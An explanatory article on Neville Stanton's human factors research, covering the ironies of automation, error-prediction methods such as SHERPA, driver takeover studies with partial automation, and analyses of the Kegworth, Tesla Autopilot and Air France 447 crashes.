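# Neville Stanton on human factors, vehicle automation and controls for AGI risk

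## Who is Neville Stanton, and what does human factors research do?

Neville A. Stanton is a psychologist and engineer who studies how people work with machines, especially machines that take over part of a person's job. He is emeritus professor of human factors in transport at the University of Southampton. Most of his research concerns cars, though he has also worked on aircraft cockpits and control rooms. Much of his research involves building and testing methods for analysing such systems. Since 2021 he has co-authored papers arguing that the same methods should help to find and control the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a non-human agent with at least human-level intelligence. That argument is based on decades of work with drivers, pilots and control-room staff.

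According to the University of the Sunshine Coast, Stanton's degrees are in human factors engineering and in two branches of psychology, occupational and applied, and he spent parts of his career at Aston, Brunel, Cornell and MIT. His 1993 doctorate was on alarms in supervisory control, where a person monitors a process run by a machine and steps in when something goes wrong. The University of Southampton says his research contributed to the first commercial version of adaptive cruise control, which Jaguar cars used to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. He was also an expert witness for Network Rail in the litigation after the Ladbroke Grove rail accident. The Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors gave him its Otto Edholm Medal in 2001 and its Sir Frederic Bartlett Medal, for a lifetime's contribution, in 2012. The Royal Aeronautical Society honoured him and his colleagues for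 research on errors caused by flight-deck design. He told an interviewer for Leesman's *A brain as good as ours* that he has retired from day-to-day teaching but keeps an office at Southampton and still works as a consultant.

### Human factors and the ironies of automation

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study and design of systems around what people can and cannot do. One of its founding stories dates from the 1940s, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis asked why pilots who had just landed so often retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps. The designer had put identical toggle switches for the gear and flaps side by side. Chapanis proposed separating the switches and making them feel different, or disabling the gear switch once the aircraft was down. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber retell the story to argue that "pilot error" was really designer error.

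Automating a job does not eliminate human error. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but designers make errors too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, he must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

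Both jobs are harder than they look. Manual skill fades without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be inexperienced when he has to take over. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. He also needs more skill than usual, because the process is behaving oddly. As for monitoring, laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The monitor also faces a logical difficulty. If the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and Bainbridge concluded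 that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task."

Bainbridge recommended alarms, regular practice at the controls or in a simulator, and automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. For failures that unfold within seconds, she required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said they should not build the process. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience. She based her argument on earlier studies of vigilance and process control, not on experiments of her own. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found the ironies still present, with new ones in cloud computing. Stanton's experiments on drivers test Bainbridge's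 predictions in cars.

### Breaking a task into steps

Before an analyst can say where a person will struggle, they need a description of what the person does. Stanton usually starts with Hierarchical Task Analysis, which John Annett and colleagues published in 1971. The analyst states a goal, divides it into sub-goals, and keeps dividing these until reaching operations, the things someone physically does. A plan at each level gives the order of the steps and the conditions for taking them. In *A Guide to Methodology in Ergonomics*, Stanton and Young (1999) describe a rule for when to stop. The analyst multiplies the probability of failing at a step by the consequences of failing, and divides the step further only if the product is too high. They add that analysts usually rely on informed judgement and seldom do the calculation.

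Their own examples are car radios. A lane change on a British motorway works just as well:

- 0\. Move one lane to the right to pass a lorry
  - 1\. Find a gap
    - 1.1 Read the speed and distance of following traffic from the mirrors
    - 1.2 Choose a gap
  - 2\. Warn other drivers
    - 2.1 Signal right
  - 3\. Cross the line
    - 3.1 Look over the right shoulder
    - 3.2 Steer into the lane

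The top-level plan is to do 1, then 2, then 3, and to go back to 1 if 3.1 reveals a vehicle alongside. The analyst can now question every step, even though the task looks trivial when set out this way. *Hierarchical task analysis of driving* applies the technique to driving as a whole. Hierarchical Task Analysis records what an observer can see and handles decisions poorly. For example, choosing a gap takes most of the skill in a lane change, but step 1.2 describes it in three words.

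### Predicting errors with SHERPA

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, starts from the completed task analysis. David Embrey devised it in the 1980s, and its early uses were in the nuclear and petrochemical industries. The analyst assigns each bottom-level step to one of five kinds of behaviour: action, retrieval of information, checking, selection or communication. Each kind has its own list of possible errors. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, uses a version with ten errors for actions (too much, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object and so on), six for checks and two for selections. The analyst picks out the errors that seem credible for each step and notes what would follow from each, whether a later step would catch it, and what might prevent it. For the lane change,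 part of the result might look like this.

| Step | Kind | Credible error | Consequence | Recovery | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Read mirrors | Retrieval | Driver glances too briefly and misses a fast car | Gap seems longer than it is | At 3.1 | Wider mirror |
| 1.2 Choose a gap | Selection | Driver picks one that is too short | Car behind has to brake | At 3.1 | Display of closing speed |
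| 2.1 Signal right | Communication | Driver gives no signal | Nobody makes room | None | Warning tone at the line |
| 3.1 Look over shoulder | Checking | Driver leaves out the check | Collision with a car in the blind spot | None | Warning lamp in the mirror |
| 3.2 Steer into lane | Action | Driver steers too far | Car drifts towards the third lane | Immediate | Lane-keeping assistance |

The analyst also rates the probability and criticality of each error as low, medium or high. No part of the procedure is automatic, and one person, who needs to know the task, judges which errors are "credible".

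*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises an objection of principle to all this. It applies Bainbridge's idea to her own discipline and argues that human factors tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability to remove, even though the usual remedies depend on it. A SHERPA table does have that slant, because it lists errors, such as a driver forgetting to look, but not helpful responses, such as a driver in the next lane seeing the danger and making room.

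### Testing the predictions

Stanton complained that his own field rarely checked whether such methods work. He borrowed his standard from psychological testing. A method should be reliable, giving similar results when the same analyst repeats it or a different one tries it. It should also be valid, meaning that the errors it predicts are the ones people make. In scoring a method, a predicted error that occurs is a hit, one that does not occur is a false alarm, and an error that occurs but was not predicted is a miss.

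Stanton and Baber tried this on a machine that sold chocolate bars. They observed 75 purchases by people who did not know they were being watched, and saw nine types of error. Thirty-six students then predicted errors with SHERPA, 36 used another method that maps the machine's states, and 36 had only a general lecture and video on human error. Students using either method had more hits and fewer misses than the unaided group. SHERPA produced the most hits but also more false alarms than the other method. Stanton and Baber thought this was because novices would rather predict too many errors than miss some. When students repeated their analyses, the correlation between occasions was a moderate 0.4 to 0.6.

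A harder test gave worse results. For their 1999 article *What price ergonomics?*, Stanton and Young trained eight people in each of ten common methods and had them predict how drivers would use a car radio-cassette. They compared the predictions with how 30 people used it.

| Method | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke level model (predicts task times) | 0.916 | 0.769 |
| SHERPA | 0.392 | 0.238 |
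| Hierarchical Task Analysis | 0.226 | 0.188 |
| Interviews | 0.449 | −0.112 |

On these scales 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so SHERPA did better than chance, but not by a great deal. The reliability column probably shows how consistent each analyst was over time. In their *Guide*, Stanton and Young use the same statistic to compare each person's first predictions with that person's second, and they judge agreement between analysts separately, by how tightly the predictions cluster. On that measure SHERPA reached an acceptable level at the second attempt. Only the keystroke model passed every test. Stanton and Young explained that the methods that scored best covered very narrow aspects of performance, and that good figures are harder to get with broader analyses. They also warned that their analysts were novices and that experts had done better elsewhere.

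A psychometric standard arguably suits SHERPA, whose output is a list that anyone can score, better than it suits Hierarchical Task Analysis, which people use mainly to understand a job. But SHERPA takes its steps from the task analysis, so it cannot flag anything the analysis leaves out.

The most favourable result comes from the cockpit. Harris and colleagues gave eight graduate engineers, none of them an expert in aviation or human factors, a task analysis of an automatic landing at New Orleans. The engineers predicted errors twice, four weeks apart. Separately, 46 airline pilots answered a questionnaire about errors they had made or knew of on that aircraft type, and reported 57. One SHERPA prediction was that a pilot would dial the airspeed into the heading knob, making the autopilot try to turn the aircraft; 78 per cent of the pilots said they had turned the heading knob by mistake.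 The eight engineers' pooled predictions gave 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections (errors that nobody predicted and nobody reported).

The authors summarised performance with a sensitivity index:

S = ½ × [hits ÷ (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)]

Guessing gives 0.5, perfect prediction gives 1, and the pooled figures come to about 0.9. Single analysts averaged 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second. Their results varied considerably. On the first attempt, one analyst had 38 hits and 29 false alarms, while another had 83 hits and 86 false alarms. Each analyst's two attempts correlated at about 0.7.

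The 0.9 is somewhat doubtful. Harris and colleagues count an error as predicted if at least one analyst named it. By that rule, the pooled results must include at least 86 false alarms, because one analyst alone raised that many, but they include only four. Each analyst's tally also adds up to about 370 judgements, while the pooled table has 240, and the paper does not explain the difference. The researchers also drew many of the questions for pilots from the same task analysis that they gave to the engineers, which makes a match more likely. The individual scores are more reliable, and they suggest that one newly trained person using SHERPA will find many of the errors that a design leads people to make, miss a fair number and predict some that never happen.

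The obvious remedy is to use several analysts, as Stanton and his co-authors recommended in 2009 after comparing methods for predicting pilots' errors. A newer method made for aviation predicted them best. The practice of testing methods has been slow to spread more widely. In 2016 Stanton looked at the books on ergonomics methods published since his original challenge and found very little change in what they reported about reliability and validity. In *Making ergonomics accountable*, Baber and Young (2021), both long-standing collaborators of his, praised the campaign and thought that much remained to be done.

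### Schemas and distributed situation awareness

SHERPA lists possible errors but does little to explain them. To explain why errors happen, Stanton often uses the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser put forward in the 1970s. In this model, a person builds mental templates, called schemas, from experience. Schemas supply expectations that direct what the person looks for and does, and what the person finds revises those expectations. For example, a driver waiting behind another car at a roundabout expects it to pull out at the next gap, so she looks right for traffic, sees a gap and starts to move. She corrects the expectation and stops if she notices the brake lights ahead, but if her schema keeps her looking right, she runs into a car that was in plain view.

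While the model describes one person's thinking, Stanton's other main idea concerns many people. Situation awareness is the usual term for knowing what is going on around you, and researchers had mostly treated it as something that an individual has or that team members share. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues treated it as a property of the whole system and defined it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". In their example, a firefighter's handheld analyser detects gas above a threshold, and he reads the display and decides to get out. The incident commander sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that the whole crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The commander never learns the gas reading and does not need it. Each party holds different information suited to its own job, and the response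 works because the information fits together and is passed on in time, here without speech.

On this view, giving everybody the same picture may waste effort, and researchers should examine whether information reaches whoever needs it. Stanton and colleagues applied the idea to the operations room of a Royal Navy frigate, using a shore-based simulator in which crew members sit side by side but talk through headsets and watch their own displays. They mapped the room as networks of people, tasks and knowledge, an approach later central to the AGI papers. They also counted the gas analyser among the agents that have situation awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. Mica Endsley, who developed the leading individual model, disputes this step. *State-of-Science*, a review of individual, team and system models, recommends choosing among them according to the problem.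 The system model takes no account of differences between individuals, as its developers openly acknowledge.

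## What happens to drivers when the car does part of the driving?

In the mid-1990s, carmakers were planning to automate steering, braking and distance-keeping. Stanton and Marsden looked to aviation to see what might go wrong, and in *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (1996) they described four recurring problems in automated cockpits. The automation delivered less than its makers had promised. It was sometimes unreliable, or so reliable that crews relied on it too much. Pilots' skills faded, and badly designed equipment led them into new errors. In one case, a China Airlines 747 lost power in an engine, and the crew left the autopilot on while they tried to restart it. The autopilot hid the first signs that the plane was going out of control, and the plane fell from 41,000 feet to 9,500 before they regained control.

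Stanton and Marsden accepted that most road accidents involve driver error, and they listed 27 common errors, each with a device that might prevent it. But they doubted that drivers needed much relief, because although overloaded people perform worse, there was little evidence that ordinary driving comes close to overloading anyone. They expected automation to make the easy parts of driving boring and the hard parts harder. They also predicted mode errors, in which a driver believes the car is in one mode when it is in another. For most tasks they preferred "co-operative" automation, which acts if the driver does not and which the driver can override.

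More than twenty years later, Stanton wrote in *Driving Automation and Autonomy* that all four problems had appeared on the road. His experiments best support his claims about over-reliance and error, but they don't show how much skill drivers lose over years of use.

### When cruise control fails

In 1997, Stanton, Young and McCaulder ran one of the first tests. Twelve people drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control (ACC). At one point the ACC stopped keeping its distance and the car closed on the vehicle ahead, which four of the twelve drivers hit. *Automotive automation* (Young and Stanton, 1997) gave a similar account of the early results from the Southampton simulator, reporting that automation reduced workload and that a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively take back control after a failure.

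Four out of twelve is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of anything from about one in ten to two in three. The workload result has also been inconsistent. Young and Stanton (2004), in *Taking the load off*, pointed out that their 2002 experiment found no effect of ACC on spare attention, although it used the same simulator, the same measure and a similar driving task. In a later American simulator study with sixty drivers, having ACC made drivers no less safe when they faced braking too hard for it to handle. Those drivers got a warning, which may explain much of the difference.

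Drivers also seem to take longer to brake. Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, timed skilled and unskilled drivers in a simulator under two levels of automation and reported a "striking increase" in reaction times compared with manual driving. However, their manual figures came from earlier data, so other differences between the experiments may account for some of the increase.

How well drivers respond also depends on what they have to notice. In simulator experiments with imperfect automation, de Winter, Stanton and two colleagues found that people responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often failed to react when the automation failed while the car was moving slowly. Unlike a pedestrian, an automation failure may give the driver nothing to see.

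### Does attention shrink?

Young and Stanton (2002), in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, proposed that a driver's attentional capacity shrinks when the task demands little, which would explain why a driver with less to do responds worse when the automation fails. The traditional view is that capacity is fixed, so automating the steering should leave more attention for watching the road. On their account, the driver notices no problem while demand stays low, because the smaller capacity is enough. When the automation fails, demand jumps within a second or so, but capacity takes longer to grow back. In the meantime, the driver is overloaded by a situation that someone already driving manually could have handled.

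To test this they needed to measure capacity separately from workload. Drivers in a simulator, at four levels of automation, had a second task to do whenever driving left them time, which was to compare shapes on the screen. The number of correct answers is a common measure of spare attention. Young and Stanton also recorded eye movements, which showed how long each driver had spent looking at the shapes, and so could work out a rate:

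attention ratio = correct answers ÷ time spent looking at the second task

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a driver steering manually looks at the shapes for 60 seconds and gets 30 right, or 0.5 a second. With automation she looks for 120 seconds and gets 48 right, or 0.4 a second. She has more time to spare and a higher score, so her workload has fallen, but so has her rate of correct answers. If her capacity were fixed, that rate should have stayed the same. Young and Stanton found that capacity, measured this way, fell with workload.

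The ratio could also fall because people with plenty of time don't hurry. A driver who takes her time answering will score lower per second even if her capacity is intact. Similarly, the slow reactions after a failure could come from the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. Vigilance should get worse the longer a driver monitors the car, whereas capacity should follow the demands of the task and shrink soon after they drop. Slow reactions at the end of a dull drive are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is right.

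Stanton's editorial describes an experiment by Pampel and colleagues in which drivers either monitored the road or played a game on a tablet, then had 5 or 50 seconds' notice before taking over. They controlled the car better with 50 seconds' notice. Given enough time, those who had been playing also seemed better prepared than those who had been monitoring. Stanton suggests that the game kept their attentional capacity from shrinking, although it may just have kept them from getting bored. Either way, designers have a dilemma, because drivers who only monitor may lose the attention they need to take over, while those doing something else have to stop doing it first.

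### How long does a driver need to take over?

Some planned systems would let the driver do something else until the car reaches its limits and asks for help. The driver then has to take over within whatever warning time the car can give. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, argued that researchers had concentrated on emergencies and neglected routine handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. They had 26 people drive a simulator in two conditions, once reading a newspaper while the car drove and once monitoring it. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers were aged 20 to 52, the car was doing 70 mph in normal motorway traffic, and requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

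Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Those with a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of these times and about 800 metres in the longest.

Stanton advised designers to accommodate the whole range of takeover times, not just the mean or median. Most takeover times are short, but a few are very long, so the average doesn't reflect the slowest drivers, who are most at risk. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and repeatedly found this pattern. In one large set of studies the average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. If a carmaker allowed only the average time, a sizeable minority of drivers would not yet have taken control.

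The 25.7 seconds is not an emergency reaction time, because nothing in the experiment required drivers to hurry. They may be much quicker when a lorry is stopped ahead. Eriksson warned against the opposite mistake of using a figure from emergency studies, such as seven seconds, for routine handovers. Drivers may then swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable when avoiding a crash but dangerous in ordinary traffic.

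Stanton later criticised this line of research. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, noted that 96 per cent of 129 takeover studies had used simulators, and that drivers had received a request in 93 per cent of the reported cases. But when automated test cars on American roads returned to manual control, which happened nearly 160,000 times, the human had acted first in about three-quarters of cases. To give the usual seven seconds' notice, a car at 120 km/h would also have to detect a hazard 233 metres away, and they asked why a car that could do so reliably couldn't brake by itself. They admitted that they had "participated enthusiastically" in such studies.

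De Winter and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton as confirming that five or seven seconds is not enough in an emergency, but that experiment studied unhurried handovers, so it cannot confirm this. Their better argument is that even when emergency takeovers take only one to four seconds on average, some of the slowest drivers will still crash.

Takeover speed may also be the wrong thing to optimise. Louw and colleagues (2017) found that a long takeover time did not predict whether a driver would collide, but starting to avoid the hazard late did. A driver can take the wheel quickly and still not know how to respond. Practice seems to help with routine handovers, at least. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* describes an on-road experiment in which twenty people drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, and their transition times fell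 as they gained experience.

### Ten seconds, and handovers that drivers can adjust

Stanton told Leesman that his team's research for Jaguar Land Rover found driver response times ranging from a few seconds to half a minute. He called this "a shock for the vehicle industry", which had been assuming ten seconds. The interview presents these as emergency responses, but the published range of that size comes from unhurried handovers, so the finding may be less alarming than it sounds.

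Regulation still uses the ten-second figure. In a later lecture, Eriksson quoted the United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, which say that if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. A slow driver therefore does not automatically crash, but the car may already be carrying out the manoeuvre when he looks up, and he has to understand that too.

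Stanton's team responded to the variation by letting drivers adjust the handover. Most people found that a single design gave them too much information or too little. When they could choose, takeover times improved, though "not dramatically", and people were much happier with the system. Clark's Southampton doctoral thesis, *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles* (2020), treated the handover as a communication problem and used ideas about how people communicate to design new interfaces. Stanton's editorial also reports that takeovers go better when the driver sets the pace than when the vehicle does. That helps on the approach to a motorway exit but not when the car suddenly hands back control, and he lists emergency takeovers among the unresolved problems.

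### Twelve drivers in a Tesla

In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch it constantly. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018), Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, including Stanton, filmed twelve people doing this in a Tesla Model S on public roads and motorways in Warwickshire. Each drove for about 40 minutes after a short introduction to Tesla's Autopilot, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. If the driver's hands were off the steering wheel for 60 seconds, the car displayed a message to hold it, then sounded a tone 15 seconds later.

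| What the researchers saw | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Message to hold the wheel | 20 | 11 |
| Message followed by a tone | 7 | 5 |
| Driver mistaken about the car's mode | 5 | 4 |
| Activity unrelated to driving | 3 | 2 |
| Warning to take over immediately | 2 | 2 |
| Driver deliberately tested the system's limits | 2 | 2 |
| Collision warning | 1 | 1 |

One driver took his hands off the wheel as soon as Autopilot engaged and looked around at the traffic, apparently at ease. He missed the message, was confused by the tone, and put his hands back after 77 seconds because the safety driver told him to. Another driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take a motorway exit. He held his hands just off the wheel, ready to step in, but he had already nudged it and switched the system off without realising, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car did not turn off, he took hold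 of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". Stanton and Marsden had predicted this kind of mode error in 1996.

The researchers report a total of 21.75 minutes of hands-free driving in roughly eight hours. That is exactly the sum of 20 spells of 60 seconds and seven more of 15 seconds, so it appears to leave out every spell too short to trigger a message. On the other hand, the footage came from an experiment on handovers that prompted people to give up and resume control, and the researchers did not compare it with the same people driving manually. Most of the drivers acted as monitors most of the time, but without eye tracking the researchers could not tell how well they were monitoring.

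Drivers can trust automation too much or too little. One driver in the Tesla said "it is so easy to get used to this", while the one who got the collision warning, a false alarm about a car waiting to turn right, drove manually for the rest of the trip. In *Automatic Intelligent Cruise Control*, Stanton and Young (2006) found that drivers' workload, stress and awareness of the situation all fell when the car controlled its own following distance. Trust did not change, although they had expected it to fall.

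Drivers may also respond to a gain in safety by driving more riskily, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. Stanton and Marsden considered a strong version of this idea, Gerald Wilde's theory that people keep their level of risk roughly constant. They concluded that automation would make the effect worse, though they acknowledged that the theory was controversial.

### Keep the driver in control, or do without one

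Banks and colleagues concluded that either the person should keep control of the steering or the speed, or the car should need no human backup in the conditions it is built for. They wanted carmakers to skip the stages in between, in which a person supervises the car or waits to take over. Twelve short drives are not enough to support such a broad proposal, and they rely mostly on older research on vigilance to justify it. But they did observe people slipping out of the monitoring role within 40 minutes, even with a camera running and a safety driver beside them.

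In *Keep the driver in control* (2016), Banks and Stanton tested automation that suggested manoeuvres such as overtaking and let the driver accept or ignore them. Workload still rose and trust fell, which they attributed to the system's design. So leaving the driver formally in charge is not enough to prevent these problems. Their book *Automobile Automation* treats the driver and car as one system, with cognitive tasks shared between them, in line with Stanton's work on distributed situation awareness.

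They also modelled the driver's changing role with Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which describes a system as linked networks of tasks, agents and information. Automation added only one task for the driver, but it made the automated controller the dominant agent and increased the number of items of information by a quarter. Stanton concludes that monitoring is more demanding than driving. This conclusion and the simulator studies in which automation reduced workload can both be true if drivers find monitoring easy because they are not really doing it. He compares proper monitoring to the work of a driving instructor, who has to watch both the learner and the road and keep deciding whether to intervene. He estimates that people can keep that up for about 20 minutes.

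### Newer cars and driver monitoring

Tests on real vehicles in 2025 support his worry about the driver as last line of defence. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One car issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone can respond in that time, so the driver must already have seen the problem to react before the car leaves the lane. Two cars are too few to represent the market, but the result fits de Winter and colleagues' complaint that drivers in laboratory studies get a timely request that drivers on the road may never receive.

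Liang and colleagues are more hopeful about cars that let the driver look away. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need to take back control, then add a margin. Too little notice leads to a bad takeover, but so does too much, because people may treat an early request as a false alarm. The car would have to assess its driver's state and predict its own limits early enough to give the extra time. Liang and colleagues say the proposal needs more investigation.

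Driver monitoring has also improved since the Tesla study, when the car monitored drivers by checking for hands on the wheel. Many cars now use a camera to track the driver's eyes, and European Union rules extend a requirement for distraction warnings to all newly registered cars from July 2026. This weakens the claim that inattentive drivers must go undetected under partial automation. A camera would probably have detected the man in the Tesla study who drank coffee with no hands on the wheel and later turned round to chat to the experimenter. It might well have missed the driver who went 77 seconds without touching the wheel, because he was watching the traffic and seemed alert. If Young and Stanton are right about attention, a driver can keep his eyes on the road and still lack the capacity to take over.

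## Who or what is to blame when an automated vehicle or aircraft crashes?

In his earlier work on road safety, Stanton looked for the driver's error and for a device that might prevent it. By 2016 he and his colleagues were arguing that awareness of a situation belongs to the whole system of people and machines, so pilots do not lose it. This change is contentious because courts and investigators still have to decide who was at fault.

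### Matching errors to devices

Research had suggested that driver error contributes to as many as three-quarters of road crashes, but researchers knew fairly little about which errors drivers make or why. In *Human error taxonomies applied to driving*, Stanton and Salmon (2009) sorted the errors by the mental process that fails: perception, attention, situation assessment, planning and intention, memory and recall, or the execution of an action. For example, a driver who never sees a motorcycle has made a perceptual error, one who sees it but misjudges its speed has assessed the situation wrongly, and one who presses the accelerator instead of the brake has failed in execution. They then specified technologies that might prevent the errors or limit the damage.

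An engineer can use such a list directly. But each remedy gives the driver another automated system to understand, and drivers in Stanton's earlier simulator studies had struggled when such systems failed. Stanton and Salmon also listed conditions that cause errors, so they didn't blame only the driver. Still, classifying an error as "situation assessment" doesn't explain why a competent person assessed the situation wrongly.

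*Managing error on the open road*, a review that Stanton co-wrote with Salmon, Lenne and others a year later, found only limited use of error models and error-management methods in road safety.

### Kegworth: a wrong action that seemed to work

Stanton used the perceptual cycle to explain errors. In this cycle, people's expectations guide what they do, and what they find revises those expectations. Plant applied it to the Kegworth air crash in a chapter of her doctoral thesis, and she and Stanton published the analysis in 2012 as "Why did the pilots shut down the wrong engine?"

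The aircraft, a Boeing 737-400 only two months in service, was flying from London to Belfast on 8 January 1989 with 118 passengers and eight crew, according to Human Factors 101's *Kegworth*. One engine failed and the crew shut down the other. The aircraft crashed on the M1 motorway just short of East Midlands Airport, and Human Reliability's *Kegworth Revisited* reports 47 deaths.

The cycle helps explain the mistake. A fan blade had broken in the left engine, and the pilots felt heavy vibration and smelt smoke. The captain thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, and he believed from what he knew of other aircraft that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. His schema, or mental template, therefore led him to suspect the right engine. When he asked the first officer which engine was in trouble, the first officer began to say the left and then said the right.

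The pilots throttled back the right engine, and by coincidence the smell and shuddering faded. To throttle back, they had disconnected the automatic throttle, which had been feeding extra fuel to the damaged left engine, and that engine settled down. This seemed to confirm what the pilots expected, so they shut the right engine down. A small gauge still showed high vibration on the left, but pilots had learned on older aircraft to distrust such gauges. Some people in the cabin had seen flames from the left engine and heard the captain announce that the trouble was on the right, but nobody told the cockpit. The left engine failed when the pilots increased its power on the approach.

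Normally the cycle corrects errors, because people notice when events don't match what they expected. At Kegworth, the evidence appeared to confirm the pilots' expectation for long enough that they stopped looking further. "Pilot error" accurately describes what they did, but it gives engineers no reason to enlarge the gauge and airlines no reason to encourage cabin crew to speak up.

### Driver error or designer error?

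On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found no design defect. It attributed the crash to human error and speculated that the driver had been distracted for an extended period.

Banks, Plant and Stanton disagreed in *Driver error or designer error* (2018). They drew the perceptual cycle twice, once as the design required and once as they thought it had run.

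| Part of the cycle | What the design required | What Banks and colleagues think happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A blue icon shows that Autopilot is on, and the trailer is visible ahead | The icon was blue, but Autopilot did not respond to the trailer |
| Schema | Autopilot needs constant supervision | Autopilot can manage without it |
| Action | Driver keeps hands on the wheel, sees the conflict and takes over | Driver leaves the wheel alone and takes no evasive action |

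The driver had owned the car for about nine months and had posted YouTube videos of himself testing Autopilot. Banks and colleagues argue that when a system works nearly all the time, its user comes to expect that it always will. On the last journey, Autopilot was on for about 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that. It gave him seven visual warnings, six of which escalated to a tone, and he responded by touching the wheel for one to three seconds at a time.

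Banks and colleagues say that the car gave a warning only after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel. One warning for every minute his hands were off the wheel would have meant about 36 warnings, so the car must have allowed much longer spells without one. That supports their case against the design better than the blue icon does. The driver could ignore the road for most of the journey, and a brief touch of the wheel counted as proof that he was paying attention.

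The second federal investigation came closer to their view. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for how the car judged whether they were engaged. But the board also included the Tesla driver's inattention in the probable cause, along with the lorry driver's failure to give way, which neither "driver error" nor "designer error" covers.

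The psychological part of the analysis is much weaker. Banks and colleagues conclude that the driver failed to activate the appropriate schema, one of three kinds of schema error described by the psychologist Donald Norman. Their evidence fits another kind, activating the wrong schema, equally well. Nobody could ask the driver, and they acknowledge that their diagrams are subjective inferences from official reports and cannot be validated. Their criticism of the design holds without the diagrams, because it rests on the warning record and on decades of research showing that people monitor reliable machines badly.

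After the crash, Tesla introduced a "strikeout" that disables Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver doesn't respond adequately to warnings. Banks and colleagues thought the basic problem remained, because the driver still had to supervise a car that seemed not to need supervision.

### Can a pilot lose situation awareness?

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered severe weather over the Atlantic. Ice blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying took over and pulled back on his sidestick, which put the aircraft into a steep climb and then a stall. A stall warning sounded 75 times. His colleague apparently didn't know that he was holding the stick back, and when the pilot flying told the captain, the aircraft was less than a minute from hitting the ocean. All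 228 people on board died, about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

French investigators reported that the crew had not recognised the stall or found the right procedure. In the usual language of accident reports, the pilots had lost situation awareness. Salmon, Walker and Stanton rejected this explanation in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure* (2016), arguing that the whole system of crew, cockpit and aircraft had lost situation awareness. Griffin, Young and Stanton had analysed the Kegworth crash in a similar way in 2008.

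They divided the flight into three phases: up to the disconnection, the crew's first response, and the captain's return from his rest break. For each phase, an analyst used the investigators' report and the cockpit recording to draw a network of the information in use, then listed what was missing. A second analyst helped refine the networks, and a third produced a separate set to check them. The third agreed with the other two on 91 per cent of the information present and 75 per cent of the information missing.

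They looked above all at "transactions", in which one person or device passes information to another, and found four ways in which these had failed:

- **Absent:** the two pilots' sidesticks moved independently, so one pilot could not easily tell what the other was doing, and neither the aircraft nor his colleague told him.
- **Inappropriate:** the frozen tubes sent false airspeeds to the cockpit systems.
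- **Incomplete:** the pilots did not give the returning captain the full sequence of events.
- **Misunderstood:** the stall warning sounded, but the crew never discussed it.

The first faulty exchange of information, the false airspeeds, involved no human. Much of the other missing information should also have come from the cockpit. A display meant to list faults and procedures, for instance, showed a series of confusing messages and no relevant procedure. Salmon and colleagues therefore suggested feedback through the sidesticks as well as better communication between pilots. An inquiry into the pilots' awareness alone might have missed the need for sidestick feedback.

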